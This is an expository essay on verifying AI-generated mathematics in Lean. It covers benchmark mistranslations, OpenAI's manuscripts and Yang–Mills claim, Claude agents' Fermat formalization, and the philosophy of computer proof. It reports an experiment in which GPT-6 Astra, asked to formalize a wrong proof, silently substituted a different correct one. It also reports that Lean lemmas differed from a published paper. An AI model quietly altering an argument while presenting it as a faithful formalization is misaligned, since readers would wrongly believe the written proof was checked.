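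Automatic translators make both kinds of mistake. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Lean experts sorted the failures of three systems on the benchmark's test problems. Wrong, missing or incomplete content made up 57% of the failures for a translator from the Kimina project, 17.5% for Herald and 6.5% for OpenAI's o4-mini. These percentages cover only each system's failures, so they do not rank the systems by accuracy. A low share can mean that most of the failures did not compile, which is better because the user finds out immediately. All three systems date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger models have since replaced them.

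Even a good formal statement needs maintenance as Lean and its library change. *Fyan* (2026), a paper on a system for translating whole documents, updated miniF2F and ProofNet to a recent version of Lean and found 66 statements that used notation the library had retired and ten that no longer compiled. Another 14 ProofNet entries were definitions, with nothing to prove. A maintainer who repairs an old statement in a hurry can change its meaning.

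Misstatements can make the scores that developers report too high or too low. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran two AI provers on 20 problems with certified faults. Neither solved any, because the statements were unprovable. After the researchers corrected the statements by hand, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Correcting ProofNet's weakened statements, however, lowered the pass rates. The two effects can partly cancel within one benchmark, so a plausible overall score does not show that the benchmark's statements are correct.

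### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The next day it withdrew three of them. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a wrong sign invalidated a central argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on a construction that failed with it. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying hypotheses. It said it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

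*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of Buzzard's Xena project, which introduces mathematicians to Lean, shows that none of the three withdrawn manuscripts came with Lean code. The withdrawals are weak evidence in Lean's favor, because the three manuscripts shared one error and so amount to a single failure, and more than half of the collection had no Lean code anyway. A better reason to trust the manuscripts with Lean code is that a wrong sign in a Lean proof would normally stop it from compiling.

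The post puts the share of papers with Lean code at around 45%. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives about 42% for main results. The two figures measure different things, because a paper can come with Lean code that does not cover its main result. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and in around 38 of those cases, or about 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem.

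Paper 194, for example, announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that has been open since 1960. The main theorem in the accompanying Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which is an impressive achievement according to the post, but is not the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the main theorem in every case. According to the post, the company seems to have published while some formalizations were still incomplete and included whatever it had.

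The Lean statements in the 38 cases may be faithful to a corollary or a lemma, so they are not mistranslations in the usual sense. The misunderstanding arises when someone sees a paper and a Lean file side by side and assumes the file checks the result named in the paper's title. By mid-November, nobody had systematically compared the formal statement with the printed theorem for many of the other papers, though the post gives no reason to expect failures.

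Checking that a formal statement matches the theorem in a paper takes more work for a collection like OpenAI's than for a famous conjecture. In a discussion that Rute (2025) opened, *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Timothy Chow pointed out that an ordinary referee will find it very hard to confirm that a Lean theorem matches a particular theorem in a preprint, even with a cooperative author. A well-known open problem can have one formal statement that many people inspect, but each of OpenAI's papers needs its own, which often only a few specialists can judge. Buzzard looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his own field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and one of those had a formal verification.

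The manuscripts without Lean code still need ordinary refereeing. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of them to be correct or fixable but thinks some will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

### Lemmas that differ from the paper

A Lean file can match a paper's main theorem and still differ from the paper everywhere else. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. It published a paper and Lean code that it said formalized the paper's results. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the paper with the code.

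Lemma 8.6 of the paper controls the first m derivatives of one function by the first m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it needs m + 5. The extra derivative is needed because the two proofs sum different infinite series. Elsewhere, the paper bounds a pressure term by a single quantity, while the Lean version uses an additional one, and neither bound can easily replace the other.

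A small experiment they ran suggests how this happens. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof wrongly factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, while the expression is 1 there. When they asked the model to put this argument into Lean, it returned a correct proof based on the right factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted that proof, but the original argument was still wrong.

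Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code supports the theorem, and they do not claim that OpenAI's written proof contains an error. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen told the press much the same, and OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If they did, a mathematician who wants to use the paper's estimate with m + 4 derivatives has to check the written argument for it, because the kernel has checked only the weaker estimate.

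## Testing a formal statement, and how much of it must be read

Pollack advised reading a theorem's statement and the definitions behind it, but not the proof. Readers can stop at notions they already trust and skip any lemma or definition that appears only in the proof. For example, someone who only wants to know whether solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up can ignore the difference between the lemmas with m + 4 and m + 5 derivatives, because neither is part of the theorem's statement.

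A definition can depend on a theorem. An author might prove that some number has a certain property, then use `Classical.choice` to define c as a number with that property. To understand c, a reader has to know the property, which is in the theorem's statement, but can skip the proof, since in Lean c is the same number whichever proof is used.

How much must be read therefore depends on the subject of the theorem and on how much of that subject a trusted library already covers, not on the length of the proof. Two AI projects from August 2026 are near opposite ends of the scale.

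### Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in eleven days. The people involved set priorities and offered encouragement, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents wrote the rest, except for 106 files they adapted from earlier human projects.

The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. The agents succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform that Columbia University's DAPLab helped build. DAPLab (2026) describes it as a tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. Each node, called a card, holds one theorem statement. An agent that cannot prove a card directly can derive it from simpler statements and post those as new cards. The final tree had 29,511 theorems.

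Agents usually reviewed one another's statements before anyone tried to prove them, since work on a false statement is wasted. On the last morning, an agent reported that it had approved a false lemma. Another agent had found the counterexample by "computing a case my [review] had argued instead of computed". That evening an agent realised that it had approved a second false statement, which relied on cancelling r from rF = rG to get F = G. This can fail when multiplying something nonzero by r gives zero. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, 2 × 3 and 2 × 9 both come to 6.

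Prove2Me checks each card separately and assumes the statements beneath it. Two cards could in principle each depend on the other, so marking every card "proved" does not by itself prove the theorem. Anthropic's team therefore rebuilt the whole tree as a single Lean project, whose build fails unless the final theorem depends on exactly the three standard axioms. Comparator then matched the theorem to a reference file that imports only Mathlib, and nanoda, slightly modified for speed, accepted every declaration. The build also derives Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from Anthropic's, so a reader who trusts Mathlib's statement does not have to read Anthropic's.

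Kevin Buzzard, who leads the human project to formalize the same theorem, did his own check, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. He compiled the code, ran the standard checking tool, and asked an AI agent to list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. Such lines could redefine notation or interfere with Lean. The agent found about 100, and Buzzard inspected them and found that they only defined a convenience tactic. The agent may have missed some lines, but comparator's result does not depend on its list.

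### When a misstated lemma matters

Suppose one of the agents had defined "modular form" wrongly. The final theorem mentions only whole numbers, and the kernel has checked that it follows from the definitions as written. So either the wrong definition would have made the proof fail, or the proof works with it and only the name is misleading.

The library with `Even` and `Odd` swapped is a small example of this. Its users can prove that either n or n + 1 is `Odd`, which in that library means twice a whole number. It follows that n(n + 1) is also twice a whole number. The lemma would mislead readers, but the conclusion is true and does not mention `Odd`.

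An intermediate lemma can mislead people who treat it as a result in its own right. The tree contains theorems named after Mazur, Ribet and Wiles, but the agents proved them only in the special cases that the argument needed. The project's documentation warns that none "should be cited as a formalisation of the general classical theorem". Importing the restricted version of Ribet's theorem into another Lean proof is fairly safe, because the kernel rejects any use of it outside its hypotheses. No such check applies when a paper's author reads only the name and cites the general theorem as formalised.

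Definitions are riskier to reuse than lemmas. In Anthropic's code, "modular" describes a chosen equation for a curve, so anyone checking a new theorem that used the word would have to read that definition too. Buzzard told Anthropic that code of this kind is now "robust enough to be built upon". That is fair for proofs that end in a familiar statement, but if a new theorem were stated in the project's own terms, somebody would first need to vet those terms. The agents also worked on each card in isolation, and about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of declarations elsewhere in the tree, so correcting a definition may require finding many copies.

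### OpenAI's ten results

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results by an internal model. According to the company's summary, reproduced in Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, they include new bounds on sphere packing and a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture (that certain groups are uniquely determined by algebras built from them). Lean code accompanied all ten, with the statements in separate challenge files.

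Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, found that the proofs take up 20.6 MB and the statements 55.6 KB, a ratio of 379 to 1. But the twelve statement files contain 218 definitions of their own, supporting 38 theorems. A reader has to compare each definition with its usual meaning, which takes far more expertise than one would expect from the file sizes.

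Anyone can repeat these counts on the public code without special knowledge of the mathematics, so it matters little that Kallel is a consultant and El Louadi works at a management school. The ratio follows from the byte totals. The total of 218 is harder to confirm from the paper, which gives separate counts for only five of the twelve files: 60 for spherical codes, 40 for a problem about lattices, 22 for Connes's conjecture, and three each for two others. These add up to 128, which leaves 90 for the other seven files.

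The meaning of these figures is less clear. The 55.6 KB excludes the Mathlib definitions that the statements use, so it understates how much someone who does not already trust Mathlib must read. The count of 218 gives a simple abbreviation the same weight as a definition of a Turing machine. Kallel and El Louadi criticize the files for not using the library's definitions, but they do not show how many of the 218 notions the library had, and a project must write its own definition of any notion the library lacks.

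Kallel and El Louadi also raise a doubt, which a reader can settle, about how the Connes file defines property (T). Roughly, a group has this property if, whenever it acts by length-preserving linear maps on a Hilbert space (a version of Euclidean space that may have infinitely many dimensions) and almost fixes some vector, it exactly fixes some nonzero vector. The Lean definition considers only Hilbert spaces in the same universe as the group, and they leave experts to decide whether this restriction is harmless.

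Restricting the definition to spaces in the group's own universe does not change which groups satisfy it. Suppose an action on some enormous space broke the rule, with v as the almost fixed vector. The smallest closed subspace containing v and all its images under the group would also break the rule. The size of the group limits the size of that subspace, so the group's universe contains a copy of it, and the group would fail the restricted definition too.

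A public dispute about the same result concerned another condition. Within a day of the release, a critique claimed that OpenAI's groups lacked the infinite conjugacy classes that the conjecture requires. Kallel and El Louadi report that the formal statement includes this condition and defines it in the standard way. But they think that reading the statement cannot settle the dispute, because the critique questions whether certain lemmas apply to OpenAI's groups. They are mistaken about the Lean theorem, since the kernel would have rejected the proof if those lemmas had not applied. The critique could still have found a gap in the written argument.

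The project's records list the statements as "agent-reviewed", so there is no record that a human specialist compared them with the original problems. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) later reviewed 18 assessments covering all ten results and found no confirmed error in a main result. This is modest evidence about the Lean statements, because the assessments vary in depth, many concentrate on the written proofs, and they come from the Sienickis' own review project. There is separate evidence that Connes's conjecture is false, because the mathematician Zhou, working independently with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, found a pair of groups that refutes it, although OpenAI's theorem claims an infinite family.

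### Tests and what they miss

An expert can read a statement carefully and still overlook a case, as Loeffler did with s = 1, so it helps to test a statement as well as read it.

Using definitions from a shared library is the easiest precaution. Many people have read Mathlib's definition of a prime number and proved theorems with it, whereas only its author may have read a local definition. But a sound definition can still be wrong for a particular statement, as `LSeries` would be in the Riemann hypothesis. Two library definitions can also share a name. During the Fermat run, a file failed to compile because `Gamma` could mean either a function of complex numbers or a group of matrices. The error appeared only because the file had opened both parts of the library that define `Gamma`.

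For a new definition, an author can prove facts that it ought to satisfy, often called sanity lemmas. Here is an attempt to define what it means for a sequence a to tend to a limit L:

```lean
def TendsTo (a : ℕ → ℝ) (L : ℝ) : Prop :=
  ∃ N : ℕ, ∀ ε : ℝ, 0 < ε → ∀ n ≥ N, |a n - L| < ε
```

The intended meaning is that for any margin ε, however small, the terms eventually stay within ε of L. Several reassuring lemmas have proofs: a constant sequence tends to its value, no sequence has two limits, and the sum of two convergent sequences tends to the sum of their limits.

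But the author cannot prove that 1/(n + 1) tends to 0, because the claim is false under this definition. For any N, setting ε = 1/(N + 1) and n = N would require 1/(N + 1) to be less than itself. The quantifiers are in the wrong order. The definition requires a single N that works for every ε, which is possible only if the sequence equals L from some point on. The correct version begins "for every ε there is an N".

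The lemmas that passed are general laws that also hold for sequences that eventually become constant. A specific sequence that approaches its limit without ever reaching it revealed the mistake. A good set of sanity lemmas should therefore include borderline examples, some that should satisfy the definition and some that should not.

Small numerical cases are useful for the same reason, and the false lemma on the last morning of the Fermat run shows that they can catch errors even when the argument is plausible. They are less useful for checking that a list is complete. Claude checked a statement that the curve y² + y = x³ + x² − 9x − 15 has exactly three rational points: (5, 9), (5, −10) and a point at infinity. Both sides equal 90 at the first two, so those points are on the curve. Such arithmetic cannot show that there are no others, so Claude relied on published work by the mathematician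 John Cremona for that.

Deriving a known consequence tests whether a statement is strong enough. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture bounds the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r. According to Kallel and El Louadi, Scharf pointed out in 2017 that c may depend on the packing, whereas the intended statement has one c for all packings. In either version c/r shrinks to zero as r grows, so both imply the traditional conjecture that no packing of all space has density above π/√18. The difference therefore does not matter for the traditional conjecture, and deriving that conjecture could not have revealed it. Proving the formal statement equivalent to a trusted one is a stronger test, if a trusted one exists.

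A prover can also try to refute the statement. Axiom Math's *verify_proof*, a tool for checking Lean proofs, has an option that tests whether a submitted file proves the negation of the given statement. This can catch a theorem that is false because it lacks a hypothesis. It cannot catch a theorem whose hypotheses contradict one another, because that theorem is true and so cannot be refuted. To detect the contradiction, the prover has to try to derive `False` from the hypotheses alone. Alternatively, the author can rule out a contradiction by giving an example that satisfies all the hypotheses. None of these checks detects a statement that is true and has consistent hypotheses but is weaker than the intended claim.

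Translating a formal statement back into prose can reveal such weaknesses, especially if the translator has not seen the original claim. But a translator who trusts names will turn the swapped library's `odd_add` into a claim about odd numbers, and one who knows the subject may supply a missing condition without noticing. Comparing the translation with the original claim also requires an accurate copy of that claim. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a reviewer who found an apparent error in one of OpenAI's ten papers because the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, which turned a probability of failure into a probability of success.

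Two people or two AI models can formalize a claim separately and try to prove their versions equivalent before anyone proves either one. If the versions differ, at least one should be rechecked. Equivalent versions can still both be wrong if the translators made the same mistake or started from the same faulty source. Two people who both worked from Erdős's 1997 wording of problem 124 would have agreed on the easy version.

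### What it means for Yang–Mills theory to exist

These tests work only if people agree on the informal claim, and sometimes they don't. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe the forces between elementary particles, and its quantum version makes extremely accurate predictions. One of the Millennium Prize problems asks for a proof that the quantum theory exists as a mathematical object and has a "mass gap", which means its lightest particle has a mass above zero. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence part, with a Lean formalization finished ten days earlier.

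"Existence" can mean several things here, and Peter Woit, a critic of the announcement who blogs at Columbia, could not tell at first which one OpenAI meant. In *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (Woit, 2026) he quotes the official problem description, Jaffe and Witten's *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, which treats a construction on a finite space that wraps around on itself as a major breakthrough in its own right. The prize problem, however, concerns infinite space.

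A formal statement also has to capture what makes a theory Yang–Mills. Physicists have lists of conditions, called axioms, that any quantum field theory should meet, though in Lean's sense these are definitions rather than axioms. Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization of QFT*, proved in Lean that the free field, a theory whose particles never interact, meets one such list in four dimensions. This is a good sanity lemma, because a definition that excluded the free field would be too strict. It also shows that "there is a theory that meets the conditions" is too weak a statement of the Yang–Mills problem, since the free field would be enough to prove it. The statement must include a condition that ties the theory to the Yang–Mills equations and that the free field does not meet.

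Everything then depends on how the author defines that tie. In July 2025 Washburn (2025), a newcomer to the Lean community, presented 9,250 lines of Lean in *New Member* as a solution to the whole Yang–Mills problem, with no `sorry` and no added axioms. The main theorem asserts that a theory exists with the property `is_pure_su3_ym`. The kernel can confirm that something has this property, but not that the property's definition matches its name. Mathematicians still regard the mass gap as open. Other authors have found the problem hard to state. A project on Ecosyste.ms that writes the Millennium problems in Lean rates its own Yang–Mills statement two stars out of five, for "Partial Completion".

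OpenAI asked the Nobel laureate David Gross to form an expert committee. According to Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026), Gross recruited Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. The committee was well placed to judge the formal statement because Douglas had worked on the free-field formalization and Jaffe had written the official description of the problem with Edward Witten. Jaffe could therefore compare the formal statement with the informal claim he had co-written, whereas Erdős is no longer alive to do this for his own problems.

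On 10 November the committee declared itself satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee's members checked whether the Lean formalization, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the accompanying 1,147-page written proof. They could judge what the theorem states without understanding that proof, but they had to decide which kind of existence the problem requires and whether the Lean definitions describe the theory that physicists mean.

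In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026), Woit objects that the theorem is not the existence result that the prize requires. Jaffe and Witten's description of the problem states, "We specifically exclude weak-existence (compactness)", and Woit thinks this is exactly what OpenAI's model proved. A compactness argument shows that a series of approximations to the theory stays within fixed bounds, and concludes that some selection of them converges. Different selections can have different limits. For example, the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … is bounded, and taking every second term gives a limit of 0 or 1, depending on where the selection starts. A compactness argument can therefore establish that a limiting theory exists while leaving open whether it is the only one and what it is like. Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* reports that OpenAI's paper acknowledges that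 it proves neither a unique limit in infinite space nor a mass gap.

The description makes an exception for proofs that also show, by further arguments, that the limit has certain features, "such as the existence of a mass gap and the axioms". This can mean that both are required, or that they are only examples of features that would be enough. On the first reading, OpenAI's theorem falls short because it doesn't establish a mass gap. On the second, a proof that the limit satisfies the physicists' axioms might be enough. Woit takes the stricter view and wants the mass gap or something comparable, while the committee judged that the proof had satisfied the existence part. They can disagree while accepting the same Lean theorem, because the dispute is over what the English sentence means.

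The committee later released the written proof along with further assessments. Woit complains in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (Woit, 2026) that the assessments mostly just check that the Lean formalization agrees with the claims in prose. That check is essential, but it compares the Lean theorem with OpenAI's manuscript. Determining whether the manuscript's theorem is half of the Millennium problem requires comparing it with Jaffe and Witten's text.

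## From a proved statement to a known theorem

The committee that accepted OpenAI's Yang–Mills theorem had good reason to believe it, although its members did not claim to fully understand the written proof. We assume from here on that the kernel worked correctly, the axioms are sound and the formal statement means what people take it to mean, so the theorem is true. Whether anyone knows it depends on what knowing a theorem involves. People have argued about that since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four colour theorem.

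### Four ways to have a theorem

Saying that mathematicians "have" a theorem can mean any of four things:

- The statement is true, whether or not anybody has thought of it.
- Somebody is justified in believing it.
- Somebody understands an argument for it and can see why it holds.
- Mathematicians accept it and use it in their own work.

A theorem can be true, accepted and even justifiably believed before anyone understands a valid proof of it. Fermat's Last Theorem was already true in 1637, when Pierre de Fermat wrote it in the margin of a book, more than 350 years before anyone published a valid proof. According to the four colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw in it eleven years later. In those years the theorem was true, many mathematicians accepted it,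 and anyone who relied on Kempe's proof was arguably justified in believing it, but nobody yet had a valid argument to understand.

Kempe had the right plan. Suppose some map needs five colours, and take the smallest such map. Kempe listed a few configurations of regions, at least one of which must appear in that map, and tried to show that it cannot contain any of them, but he failed on the last one. Appel and Haken followed the same plan with a list of 1,936 configurations, later cut to 1,482, and used a computer to check each one. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Kempe's method of swapping colours remained at the core of later proofs, so mathematicians learned a good deal from his argument even though it failed. The 1976 proof, by contrast, gave them good evidence that the theorem was true, but no person could follow it all the way through.

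### The social process

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argue that mathematicians believe a theorem because people have read the proof, refereed it, discussed it, put it in their own words, generalized it, used it and connected it with other theorems, not because the proof could be translated into formal logic. For example, few logicians believed Paul Cohen's proofs when he announced in 1964 that the usual axioms of set theory cannot settle certain questions. Others then recast his method, called forcing, in more familiar terms, and by 1976 graduate students were learning it routinely.

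They argue that a long formal proof gets none of this treatment. They imagine a programmer who submits 300 lines of code for verification and returns hours later to find the word "VERIFIED", followed by a proof of 20,000 lines. Nobody will read that proof or discuss it. The theorem is a list of facts about one program, too specialized for anyone to generalize.

The social process does two jobs, and the argument is much weaker for one of them, finding errors. The process can do this poorly, as one of DeMillo and colleagues' own stories shows. An American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find a mistake in the other's. A third group then produced a proof that supported the American result, and the Japanese group reconsidered. Mathematicians had in effect settled the question by counting two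 groups against one. If both of the original groups had tried to write their proofs in a sound proof assistant, at least one would have been unable to complete a particular step. Pollack's reply that independent checking is itself a social process is convincing when the job is finding errors.

The prediction has done better on the other job, spreading ideas, though not because people ignore machine-checked results. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the response in the six weeks after OpenAI published its ten results. One result was the first example of a group that is not "sofic", which roughly means that permutations of finite sets cannot approximate it. Fournier-Facio used the same criterion to find a different source of examples, and Kun and Thom examined how the construction works and derived more. Song strengthened OpenAI's bounds on how hard it is to approximate certain lattice problems.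 The reference site MathWorld added the new results to its entries.

So a result with a formal proof can quickly go through most of the stages on DeMillo and colleagues' list. A mathematician who uses the theorem as a lemma needs only its statement and a reason to trust it, but generalizing the proof requires understanding it. The people who extended the non-sofic construction needed to know how it works, and they could learn that far more easily from the written paper than from Lean code.

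### Is a machine-checked theorem known by experiment?

Philosophers call knowledge a priori if its support comes from reasoning alone, and empirical or a posteriori if it depends partly on experience. Mathematics is the standard example of a priori knowledge. In 1979 Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four colour theorem had ended this. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct his argument as follows:

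1. A traditional proof convinces mathematicians, can be formalized, and is surveyable, meaning that a person can go through it.
2. The proof of the four colour theorem is not surveyable, because nobody could verify the computer's calculations in a lifetime.
3. People trust those calculations because of what they know about computers, which is empirical knowledge.
4. Running the program was therefore an experiment, and the theorem is the first that mathematicians know a posteriori.

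Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. A good mathematician's argument is still a proof in the ordinary sense if a student cannot follow it, and so is one that no mathematician can follow. This answers the claim that the word "proof" has changed its meaning, but it leaves open how people who cannot follow the proof know the theorem. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that running a program is partly empirical but denied that this was new, since calculation by hand is partly empirical too. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that the theorem is known only a posteriori, and added that a computer's report that it has found a proof may deserve more trust than a person's.

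Tyler Burge defended the a priori view in a 1998 paper on computer proof. His argument starts with the role of memory in ordinary proofs. A mathematician on page 40 of a proof relies on having proved a lemma on page 3. Unless she has a reason not to, she is entitled to rely on her memory without first collecting evidence that it is accurate, as she would for an instrument. Her grounds for the lemma are still the reasoning on page 3. Burge thought a computer could play a similar part by carrying out reasoning that people understand but don't have time to do.

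On this view, it doesn't matter that the machine might be faulty. Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, explains that Burge thinks a priori grounds can support a mistaken belief and can be overturned by experience. Learning that a processor was broken would destroy the grounds for believing a theorem, but that doesn't mean those grounds were facts about processors. The argument also seems to cover proofs written by AI. Belief in such a proof rests on the kernel's check, and people understand what the kernel does at each step even though nobody can follow how the language model arrived at the proof.

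Burge had argued more generally that a person can gain purely a priori grounds from someone else's words, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)*, he later came to regard this as a large mistake. The hearer has to perceive the words, so her grounds are always at least minimally empirical. Graham lists the computer-proof paper among those that developed the abandoned theory, and the objection clearly applies to it, since somebody has to see the checker's verdict on a screen. But Burge did not adopt Tymoczko's view. He still thinks a hearer can directly accept what she is told, without inferring it from evidence that the speaker is reliable.

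Pollack concedes more than Burge's original view allowed. He thinks machine-checked mathematics differs fundamentally from informal mathematics because it depends on knowledge of the physical world, while informal mathematics needs none. One way to test this is to compare someone who runs a checker on a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with someone who reads Andrew Wiles's published proof, which is about 129 pages long and relies on many earlier results.

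A reader of Wiles's proof also depends on physical things, such as her eyes, the printed page and her memory of earlier pages. But she relies on the page less than a person running a checker relies on the screen, because she reasons through each step herself and will probably notice if a misprinted sign makes a step fail. The person running the checker sees only the verdict and has no such protection. The reader loses this advantage whenever Wiles cites an earlier result, unless she also reads its proof and the proofs it cites. In practice, she takes much of the argument on other people's word.

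According to Graham, Burge counts the support for a belief as empirical if any part of it is empirical. By this standard, nearly everyone's knowledge of Fermat's Last Theorem was empirical before any computer checked it. Pollack's difference is real for proofs short enough to hold in one's head, such as the proof that √2 is irrational, but it does not distinguish machine-checked proofs from the long human proofs they replace.

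Paulson makes a similar comparison in *When is a computer proof a proof?* (2023). He writes that critics of Appel and Haken's proof of the four colour theorem worried about errors in the program, but nobody seemed bothered about the roughly ten thousand cases that people had checked by hand, many of them by Appel's 13-year-old daughter. In the 1980s Ulrich Schmidt, an engineering student, found a mistake in the part done by hand, which Appel and Haken repaired. Pollack suggested in 1997 that the theorem could be proved formally, and Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in Coq in 2005. Readers now need to trust only a kernel that many other projects also use, instead of a program written for this one theorem.

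Paulson thinks that machine proofs can meet all three of the traditional conditions. They are already formalized, and they are convincing because a proof assistant checks more strictly than an expert does. They are surveyable if the author writes them legibly, though he admits that most authors don't. Some proofs are too large to survey however they are written. One 200-terabyte proof concerns colouring the whole numbers red and blue so that no a, b and c with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. It shows that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825.

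He accepts that people have to take such a proof partly on faith, but denies that this makes mathematics empirical. His evidence is that mathematicians never accepted numerical calculations, however extensive, as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The comparison is good because those calculations covered finitely many zeros, leaving infinitely many unexamined even if every computer had worked perfectly. A derivation covers every case, so the remaining doubt is whether the computer checked it properly. Running the check again elsewhere can reduce that doubt. Tymoczko was right that experience plays a part in how people know these theorems, but wrong to conclude that the proofs are experiments.

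### The certificate and the paper

When a paper comes with a formal proof, the computer has checked a derivation of the formal statement. The argument in the paper may differ from that derivation and may still be wrong.

Pelc (2014), in *Why Do We Believe Theorems?*, imagines that every journal required authors to attach a formal derivation of each theorem. A program would check the derivations before the paper went to referees, and each published theorem would get a certificate number that later authors could cite. A reader who trusts this system should believe any theorem with a number. She has no similar reason to believe the written proof, because nobody has checked that it matches the derivation.

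Pelc thought a flawed proof with a correct derivation was possible but unlikely, since the author would probably discover the flaw while writing the derivation. That is reasonable if a person formalizes her own argument line by line and then corrects the paper. The assumption is much less reliable when an AI model formalizes the proof, because the model may correct a flaw only in the Lean version, as GPT-6 Astra did with the wrong factorization.

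One of OpenAI's ten results concerns Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which gives the largest possible volume of a convex shape whose centre of mass is the only grid point inside it. The Lean version of OpenAI's theorem has no `sorry`, but Sienicki and Sienicki describe the verification of the written proof as incomplete because one of its two reviewers asked for a major revision, finding several steps too compressed to verify. Neither reviewer confirmed an error. If the Lean statement is faithful, mathematicians can already use the bound. To adapt the method to another problem, they would need the compressed steps, and the Lean code doesn't show that those steps work as written.

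The Sienickis distinguish between the formal statement, the theorem in the paper, and the achievement its publicity describes. Comparing the three shows whether the right theorem has been proved, but the written argument needs a separate check.

A theorem can also be true when its published proof contains an error. Bailey (2026) recounts in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* that the proof Wiles submitted in 1993 contained an error, and that he needed the help of his former student Richard Taylor to complete a valid one, published in 1995. The theorem was true throughout, and finding the error left people with only the evidence they had before the 1993 proof. The claims in the manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew in October 2026 may likewise still be true. A failed formal check is even weaker evidence against a theorem, because the mistake may be in the formalization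 alone.

Pelc doubted that formal derivations could help people believe most theorems, because nobody knew whether the derivations behind advanced mathematics were short enough to produce. He first published this argument in 2009. Fermat's Last Theorem now has a derivation that ordinary computers can check, so his objection no longer applies to that theorem, at least.

### What people learn from a formal proof

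At first, some mathematicians doubted the proof of the four colour theorem. Secco and Pereira repeat Appel's recollection of an early talk at which the audience split by age. Those over 40 could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under 40 could not believe that 700 pages of hand calculation were. The geometer William Thurston thought that the dispute had little to do with doubt. In a 1994 essay, which jasonhong quotes on Hacker News, he attributed it to "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof". That desire cannot account for the early doubts, but it explains why mathematicians remained dissatisfied after the doubts had faded.

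People can plausibly know a theorem from a machine's check without understanding its proof, though they also want to understand it. Pollack holds that belief requires a personal experience of understanding, but he lets the reader meet this requirement by understanding a simple checker instead of the proof. That gives her a reason to believe the theorem, but no idea why it holds. Even checking every line herself might not show her why. DeMillo and colleagues quote Bourbaki, the pen name of a group of French mathematicians, who wrote that someone who has only verified each step has not understood a proof. If knowing a theorem required understanding why it holds, most mathematicians would not know Fermat's Last Theorem, and many referees would not know the theorems they had approved.

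Responding to Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Kevin Buzzard wrote on his blog that "mathematically this work of anthropic tells us essentially nothing" (quoted by a commenter in a Hacker News thread started by jlebar, 2026). He had already been 99.9% sure that the existing proof was right, and most number theorists were completely sure. As far as he could tell, the formalization faithfully followed the early literature and added nothing to it. The blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), explains that the agents formalized a 1995 account of Wiles's argument, while Buzzard is working on a more modern proof.

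By Buzzard's own figures, the check could remove at most a one-in-a-thousand doubt. The theorem was already accepted and in use, and specialists understood the argument. Experts would have learned much more from a machine check of a theorem they had doubted. The Next Web paraphrased Buzzard as saying that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but he was not dismissing the work. He called it extraordinary and drew a lesson from it about how well AI can formalize.

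He also did not think Anthropic had made his own project redundant. He had promised his funders that he would add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and produce a document in which people can explore the modern proof. Anthropic's code may also help people explain the proof. Another commenter in the thread linked to a tutorial for human readers based on the code, and thought such tutorials would be hard to write without the formal proof as an outline.

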